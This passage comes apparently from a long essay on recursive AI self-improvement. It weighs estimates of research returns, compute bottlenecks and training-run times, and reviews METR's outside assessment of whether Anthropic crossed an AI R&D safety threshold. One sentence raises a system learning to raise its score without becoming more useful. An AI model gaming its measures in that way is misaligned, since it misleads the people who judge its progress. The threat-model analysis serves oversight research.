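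This result holds only if r doesn't change and nothing else interferes. Chan and colleagues list several possible obstacles. Training runs take months, and experiments need compute. The evidence on whether compute would be a bottleneck is mixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports divergent results from two versions of a model fitted to data from four AI companies. Training data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI can produce its own training data where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and much of AI research. This is mostly not possible in biology, so an intelligence explosion might make AI excellent at AI engineering well before it makes AI excellent at biology.

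The estimate of 1.40 for λ deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, as if they never got in each other's way. Ord and Tadepalli both take 1 as the maximum. The estimate is probably this high because compute grew alongside the workforce, and the effects of both were attributed to researchers.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, while the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. If λ is 1 and r stays at about 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17. Forethought's central assumptions put the equivalent of λ at 0.3, because progress depends on compute as well as research labour. With that value and the same r, the speed-up takes about six years. People who agree on r could therefore still disagree about whether governments would have time to react.

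On the other hand, Chan and colleagues start their calculation at today's pace, but adding millions of researchers would presumably speed up progress immediately, before any feedback.

### Forethought's forecast

Forethought's second study includes that initial jump. In its scenario, an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Hardware stays fixed, and nobody pauses to check what is going on. Based on a survey of five AI researchers and several rough calculations, Forethought guesses that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

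How long the explosion lasts depends on how much better software can get. Forethought estimates that it could improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion. The reasoning starts from the human brain, which performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. If the first AI to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, matching the brain would be a ten-thousandfold improvement. The brain itself is probably not close to the limit, because it has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, far too few by the standards of language models. Forethought admits that much of this is guesswork.

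The study then runs many simulations with values drawn from these ranges. It measures the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting gains from both software and hardware.

| Progress | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

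Three years of progress separated GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, from ChatGPT. A similar leap from AI that already matches the best human researchers would itself be alarming. Forethought thinks 30 years of progress in one year would require a radically new kind of AI, and it warns readers not to trust the exact percentages.

Most of the speed in the typical simulation comes from the initial jump. At Forethought's central values, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, so the feedback is barely noticeable. Feedback alone would need 66 doublings to make progress ten times faster, and the software would reach its ceiling long before that. Returns also fall as the software improves, and progress starts to slow again after software has improved by a few factors of ten. Progress runs away in the mathematical sense only in the simulations with higher returns.

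Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect even less. They doubt that an explosion driven by software would last beyond a single tenfold improvement in algorithms. By contrast, Forethought gives about a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than the median scenario behind *AI 2027*. Neither Forethought's forecast nor Chan and colleagues' calculation supports Bostrom's fast take-off, which would take hours or days.

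### More researchers or better ones?

In the equation, L = CA means that better software lets a developer run more AI researchers of the same quality. Ord therefore says the equation describes an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly a labour explosion, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion.

As Tadepalli points out, the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. But a thousand students might all run the wrong experiments.

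Ord considers the efficiency model a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mixture of the two. That seems right about what they would choose, but it doesn't guarantee that they could make AI more intelligent. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Even unlimited efficiency might not produce an AI that excels at problems whose answers can't be checked this way.

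Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more tasks, and the total workforce doesn't grow. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1.

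Tadepalli estimates the capability side from METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that AI completes half the time. This has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by how task lengths are distributed, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. After allowing for the part of this progress that came from bigger computers, Tadepalli puts the capability return at 3.45, well above 1. Naam finds that benchmarks greatly overstate the tasks AI can complete in practice. That would not by itself change the estimate, because the calculation uses only the growth rate, but a widening gap between benchmarks and practice would.

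The efficiency return, the 1.07 given earlier, is the weaker of the two. In 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, both returns exceeded 1 in 49%. That share depends on inputs spread across the range of published evidence and on a model that leaves out compute for experiments, so it is not the probability of an explosion. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Better figures on how quickly AI becomes more efficient to run would therefore help more than further debate about the equation.

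Some forecasters think the main danger is that AI could become better than any human at choosing which experiments to run. Tadepalli's model has a gap here, because it would treat this only as greater efficiency on one task, and an AI with far better judgement than Radford might matter more than that.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks its defenders have assumed the necessary growth without giving much evidence for it. For instance, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer makes a proportionately more intelligent machine, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when all the easy ideas were still available.

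Bostrom supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and better software. Thorstad shows that the effort was not constant, since the research required to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. This removes Bostrom's reason for expecting recalcitrance to fall.

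The case for an explosion survives even if ideas get harder to find, because the newer estimates already include diminishing returns. Moore's law shows how progress can accelerate in spite of them. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Chips therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which corresponds to an r of about 5. This overstates what AI researchers could do alone, since the effort includes spending on equipment, and new chips need factories. Still, r can be well above 1 even when ideas become 18 times harder to find.

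Thorstad gives a less encouraging example from medicine. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. If AI software research starts to follow the same pattern, there will be no explosion. The estimates of r suggest that it hasn't done so yet.

His next objection is that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process is only ten times faster. This is correct if the remaining share stays at a tenth. But the human share shrinks in Tadepalli's estimates, and if it fell from 10% to 4%, the limit would rise from ten times to 25. It is unclear whether the share will keep shrinking, and the last few tasks may well be the hardest to automate.

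Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and similar measures. But how fast progress appears depends heavily on the units. Ord explains that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise in rating means that the odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially. The units are a problem for the optimists too, because without an agreed scale, a claim that AI will become a thousand times more intelligent has no clear meaning. The equation uses a narrower quantity, the amount of research a better AI gets done, but even that is hard to measure across different levels of ability.

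The objection that has held up best is that fast growth often doesn't last. A well-known 1960 model predicted that the world's population would approach infinity in 2026, but by 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, and in Forethought's simulations r declines from the start.

How much this matters depends on how much growth the argument requires. For Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up, software has to become about 360 times better while r stays above 1. There is precedent for a gain that large. By one of the estimates Tadepalli uses, the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about 16 times between 2012 and 2023, although growing hardware and a growing workforce helped. Thorstad argues against a much larger claim, about machines that exceed people by as much as people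 exceed mice. No estimate of r from the past decade can show whether returns would hold up that far, but research could become ten times faster, and leave governments very little time, long before machines reached that level.

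## How much does the need for experiments slow that progress?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and every experiment takes compute and time. The calculations so far are mostly based on labour alone, so progress speeds up whenever more or better researchers are added. If a developer had a million AI researchers but only enough chips to run a thousand experiments at once, most of the researchers would have to wait to test their ideas.

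Clever researchers would presumably waste fewer experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how a sceptic might reply that there is only so much waste to remove, and that each advance takes more experiments than the last because ideas keep getting harder to find. On this view, once the waste is gone, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down, however many researchers there were.

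Experiments already use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments, counting as an experiment any training that didn't directly shape a public product.

### A ceiling on speed

Economists have a standard formula for production from two inputs, the CES function (short for "constant elasticity of substitution"). For AI research it is

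Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, and α is the weight on compute. The important number is ρ (rho), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, progress requires both inputs, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute.

Suppose that K, L and Y all equal 1 today, that compute and labour have equal weights, so α is 0.5, and that compute stays fixed. If ρ is −0.2, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero as L grows, and Y approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. Progress can therefore never be more than 32 times as fast as today, even with unlimited labour. If ρ is −0.4, the ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 5.7. If ρ is zero, the formula becomes the square root of KL, which has no ceiling, and positive values of ρ give no ceiling either.

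| Research labour, with compute fixed | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 times as fast | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 109 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

One estimate for American manufacturing puts ρ at about −0.4, and critics have used it to argue that a software explosion would soon stall. Estimates from across the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from just under 2 to about 100. But ρ is hard to learn from ordinary data, because even with ten times the labour, the four columns in the first row of the table are close together. Forethought points out that the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold in the economic studies, so applying them to millions of AI researchers means extrapolating far beyond their data.

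A ceiling can also be too high to matter much. At 32 times today's pace, ten years of progress would take less than four months. The tenfold speed-up in the table needs only a thousand times as much labour, and Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could already run more AI researchers than that. If ρ is −0.4, however, their tenfold speed-up could never happen on today's chips.

Forethought thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because conversations with AI researchers made a ceiling below 10 seem implausible. A later Forethought forecast points to a slightly lower value. In that forecast, 900 times as much labour (30 AIs for every researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast) made progress about 8 times as fast. With equal weights, the formula gives that result when ρ is about −0.25, where the ceiling is 16. Some of the gap between 900 and 8 might come from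 researchers duplicating each other's work, in which case the ceiling would be higher.

Scarce compute can prevent an explosion even without a ceiling. When ρ is zero, having more AI researchers benefits only labour's share of the work. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put compute's share at about two-thirds, which cuts r, the returns to research effort, by the same proportion. This lowers their estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.4–0.6, well below the threshold of 1 for an explosion. Forethought corrected for the same problem but lowered r only from 4 to 3. This disagreement over the size of the correction matters at least as much as the exact value of ρ.

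Compute won't stay fixed. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and a company whose AI earns more money can buy more of them. The ceiling in the CES formula rises in proportion to compute, so a ceiling of 32 would become about 106 after a year at that rate. But making chips requires factories and running them requires power stations, so a developer that wanted to expand its compute much faster than this would have to wait for more of both to be built.

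### Why the same data give opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour replaces compute by looking at what AI companies buy. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A 1% fall in its relative price should raise compute per employee by more than 1% if the two can easily replace each other, and by less if they can't. This percentage increase is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ), so a σ below 1 means there is a ceiling.

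The data consist of 27 observations of wages, headcounts and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, from various years between 2014 and 2024. When compute was counted in ordinary units, σ was 2.58, so labour could replace compute quite easily.

They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's largest model. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

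The two results depend on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If researchers can always learn what they need from small models, the same chips can run plenty of experiments. But if an experiment has to use, say, 1% of the compute of the largest run, those chips can run fewer experiments as models grow. More efficient software doesn't help, because the developer will also use it to make the largest models more capable. This limit would ease only if AIs doing the research became better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

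If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu's model allows a lasting explosion only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, and they evidently haven't.

The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so the estimate near zero depends almost entirely on changes in headcount. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went on experiments implies a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, though that estimate uses a broader definition of experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote a year later, calls their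 findings inconclusive.

Forethought doubts that large experiments can be that important. Over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments near that size has fallen. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it hasn't. This is a good argument if the progress came from research, but some of it may have come from the larger training runs themselves.

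### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Ho makes that case in an essay for Epoch AI. His main example is the transformer, with figures from experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Most of this gain came from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

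A company that adopted the transformer and then kept building bigger models would seem to make rapid software progress for years, even if its researchers had no more good ideas. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware wouldn't get this benefit from scaling.

Small trials can also make a method seem better or worse than it would be in a large model. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many methods that look good in small models and then disappoint in large ones. Training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it became very important for later models, so a researcher who tested only small models might have given up on it.

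The evidence for this is still thin. The experiments behind the transformer figures went no higher than 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold advantage is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. That figure also leaves out improvements in data. Ho says that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale.

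Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, found something similar when they compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the progress than design. According to *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the data improved mainly because researchers learned to filter it and to generate more of it artificially. AI researchers could plausibly do both without larger training runs, although some improvements in data might also depend on scale.

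Ho came to think an explosion less likely than before, but still gave about a 15% chance that software would improve 100,000-fold within a year. Forethought gave nearly the same outcome a 10–40% chance. They disagree about how serious the bottleneck is, but both think an explosion of that size is unlikely, and neither rules it out.

### Could better experiments make up for fewer?

Researchers with a fixed amount of compute can still use it better by thinking harder about which ideas to test, stopping unpromising runs early and looking for smaller experiments that answer the same question. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI is sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at the company were as good as its best one instead of its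 median one. Their median answer was six times. Most economic estimates of ρ come from adding workers, so they can't show what happens when workers become this much better.

More efficient software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If training to a given level of performance takes half as much compute, a developer can run twice as many experiments at that level. This wouldn't help with experiments that have to grow with the largest models, but some improvements, such as giving a model better tools or instructions, don't need any large training run.

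Forethought also argues from economic history that labour and capital are poor substitutes over short periods but better ones over decades, when ρ looks closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones suggested that this is because people eventually invent methods suited to whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, whereas factories might take years. In principle, the AI researchers could even do a neural network's arithmetic themselves instead of running it on a chip, though that would be extremely inefficient.

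Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research is particularly suited to rapid, automated trial and error. AI's recent results in mathematics, including a Millennium Prize problem solved in 88 hours, came mostly from persistence and from connecting ideas in different fields. AI still shows little sign of being able to ask deep new questions, which is a serious limitation in mathematics, where the aim is understanding. It matters less in AI research, because developers mainly want to know whether a change makes models better. According to Patel, the last 15 years of AI progress needed little new theory. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since many people had already seen the value of its main ingredient, a method called attention.

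Trial and error works only if the AI can reliably tell whether a trial succeeded. One critic objected that choosing the right measure is most of the difficulty, because a system can learn to raise its score without becoming more useful. Patel replied that there are many good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

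*State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert on Interconnects, describes how researchers explore their data, develop intuitions and sometimes commit to a large training run on a hunch. In one of Lambert's own projects, a small set of artificial instructions unexpectedly improved the model's mathematics. The team did not get the idea from any score. Lambert thought automated trial and error was good at raising narrow scores but doubted that it would lead anyone to build something like GPT-3. He also expected companies to be too short of compute to let automated researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of it.

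AI's results in mathematics since then have weakened Lambert's doubts about whether it can discover anything important, but his point about compute has held up better. A computer can check many mathematical proofs with little computing, but testing a new way to train a model means training a model. Patel's proposed test with general relativity would need a whole model trained on old texts, and his comparison of data and designs, a small project by the standards of the big companies, may have used as much as $100,000 of computing. The comparison with mathematics shows that AI could produce and judge ideas very quickly, but a company might not be able to afford to test them all.

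### Training runs take months

More chips can shorten some experiments, but only up to a point. The growth equation doesn't include this limit, because in it every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, developers have to build and train a new system before it can help with research. Ord calls the time for one round of this process the generation time, and shows that it determines whether progress could become infinite, even in theory.

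If each round of improvement takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year. However large the finite gain from each round, AI is still only finitely good at the end of the year. To become infinitely good by a particular date, AI would have to go through infinitely many rounds before then, so the time per round would have to shrink quickly towards zero.

If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. But if each round takes six months divided by its number (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on), the total time grows without limit. A hundred rounds take about 31 months and a thousand take about 45, and no finite time is enough for infinitely many. The size of the gain from each round hardly matters, because if the rounds shrink fast enough, even the same small gain each time adds up to infinity in a finite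 time.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developers can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but they would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. Chan and colleagues say the largest training runs take three months or more.

Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each round takes three months, and the first round makes AI twice as good as it was before that round, the second four times, the third eight times and the fourth sixteen times. After a year, AI is 1,024 times as good as at the start. If every round only doubled it, AI would be 16 times as good. Real software would run into other limits if this pattern went on for long, but four rounds would be enough to transform AI research.

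Ord thinks growth is more likely to accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, then continue at a steady, much higher rate once that time can't get any shorter. Eventually it would level off as AI approached the limits of its hardware, data or design. Even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of progress every year.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much training runs would delay a software intelligence explosion. Its central assumption is that the pace of research doubles with every five doublings of software efficiency, a gain of about 32 times. To double the overall pace, a developer must also halve the length of its training runs, which it can do by using a sixth doubling to train models faster instead of making them smarter. Each doubling of the overall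 pace therefore takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

The delay is much longer if AI takes over research suddenly, before developers have had time to shorten their training runs. Forethought also modelled this case, starting with software efficiency doubling about once a month, roughly ten times the pace in early 2025. The table shows how long efficiency takes to become infinite in the model.

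| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely if training runs still take about three months when it begins. The model reaches infinity only because it treats retraining as continuous, with no minimum length. By Ord's argument, real training runs would stop the explosion before that point, although AI might already be extremely capable by then.

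Developers can partly avoid the wait by improving a model after its main training run. According to figures from Epoch AI, a single new method at this stage has often improved a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Developers could also keep working on new software during a run and put several improvements into the next one. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much progress such methods allow. If they allow a lot, the three-month limit will matter much less. Otherwise, a take-off within days is almost impossible, though one within a year or two remains plausible.

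### Tasks that AI can't do

Even with plenty of compute and short training runs, AI could get stuck on one part of the work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. If progress depends on such tasks, speeding up everything else will mostly add to the backlog of results that people must handle.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks AI will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models on large numbers of chips. Experiments would then be far easier to run, and the main constraint would be a shortage of good ideas. But he doesn't expect easier experiments to produce a dramatically different kind of model.

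A partial acceleration could look like an explosion for a while. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "growth spurts", which happen when AI improves only some of the methods used in training. Suppose training has two stages, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress will be rapid at first, but even if that stage eventually needs no compute, the total will only halve. A method may also be close to its limit already. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. AI will probably help most where testing a change takes little compute, such as in making finished models run more efficiently, and least with new model designs, which require large training runs to test.

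Such bottlenecks needn't rule out an explosion. In Tadepalli's model, one can happen even though people always keep some of the tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a study, co-written by Tom Davidson, that reaches a similar result for software and hardware research together. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

### How to settle the question

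Ho and Whitfill suggest testing these limits directly by randomly assigning researchers different amounts of compute and comparing how much progress each makes. If those with little compute do almost as well, compute is probably a weak bottleneck. Random assignment matters because companies normally give the most compute to the projects they already expect to succeed.

They also propose testing new methods at many scales, to see how often success in a small model predicts success in a large one. This is directly relevant to the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. In other experiments, researchers would combine old and new training data with old and new model designs, to separate the effects of data and design. Patel and Han attempted this, and Epoch AI would like to see such tests at larger scales and for the training that follows the main run.

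AI companies could answer some of the questions by publishing figures they already have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that they report how much they spend on experiments in each area of research and how this changes over time. Ord wants them to report their generation times, because growth rates alone can mislead. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, progress would seem to be heading for infinity, but the pattern could continue forever without reaching it.

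Only a few companies have enough compute to train the biggest models, so it would be hard for anyone else to test whether a method works at that scale. According to Ho, the study behind the transformer figures used such small models because its researchers were short of compute.

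## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies have most of the data that could settle these arguments. In 2026 Anthropic let METR see some of its data. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI speeds up AI research. METR's best guess is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI.

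### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that the scores included those of unreleased models, which METR neither asked nor got the chance to try.

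Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. Most of the evidence available to readers comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

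| | Speed compared with the earlier pace | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall best guess | about 2 times | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| AECI scores, analysed in other ways | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times the old pace, or nearly two years' worth in one year. This estimate is less certain than its confidence interval implies, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

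METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's scores may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison misleading.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that coding an idea once took a day or two, so some ideas went untested, and that AI now lets people try many more. Another researcher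 thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

This doesn't mean AI was improving itself without people. METR found that AI working alone couldn't yet add much to the parts of model training that matter most, although researchers saw "signs of life".

Readers can check only some of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The remaining benchmark data would fit anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a threefold one, so METR's confidence in a figure near two depends partly on evidence that outsiders can't check. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company.

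### The August report

The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

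METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so a company that waits for a clear crossing will probably notice it late. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, a conclusion it based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

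METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's February report (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. The report relied on a small staff survey and left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

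If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this speedup at perhaps ten times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. The estimate has three steps, each with its own assumption.

The first assumption is that AI speeds up software progress but not the growth of training compute. Suppose software and compute each used to supply half of the total progress. For the total rate of progress to double from 1 to 2 while compute still adds 0.5, software's contribution has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5, three times its old rate. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

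Next, Cotra assumes that research labour and experiment compute matter equally, and that neither limits how much progress can come from adding more of the other. The speed of software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour if experiment compute stays on its old trend.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at double speed. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the necessary speed-up would be around ten times. This would be as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

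The second assumption has the largest effect. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of software progress at about two-thirds, which would leave one-third for labour. Cotra's range of 4 to 9 would then become 8 to 27, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If labour's share were 55%, the range would be about 3.5 to 7.

Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff say they work about 12 times as fast with the company's best internal model. This is weak evidence, because the figure comes from informal polls in which people voted with emoji. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a study from early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks with AI, although they believed it had sped them up by about 20%. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought AI probably did speed programmers up, but its new experiment gave only weak evidence of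 how much, because lower pay had changed who took part and METR couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

### What eight times as much code is worth

A separate estimate starts from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculated that this would raise researchers' overall output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, if they used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else.

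The rise in researchers' total output hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers move most of their time to other work, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding about 23 times as fast, and their total output rises 2.75-fold. If code is a very good replacement, they spend nearly all their time coding, at only about four times the old speed, and their total output rises 3.1-fold.

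Kwa settled on about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. The true figure could be lower. AI may write longer code for the same job, and if it uses 1.83 times as many lines, the estimate falls to about 2. People also use AI to write things they would otherwise have skipped, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. But AI presumably helps with more than code, which would raise the figure. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

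Kwa guessed that research progress would double once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, compared with Cotra's figure of ten times. Much of the gap arises because Kwa's calculation covers only the research itself, while in Cotra's the productivity gain also has to make up for training compute that isn't growing any faster and for ideas that have become harder to find.

Anthropic's researchers may also have become much faster since July. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Two improvements of that size would multiply to 3.2, enough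 to get from 2.5 to 8. But the task had a single clear score, and AI may help far less with deciding what to work on.

### Better AI or more compute?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR credited AI with too much of the acceleration. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, their company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing.

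Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

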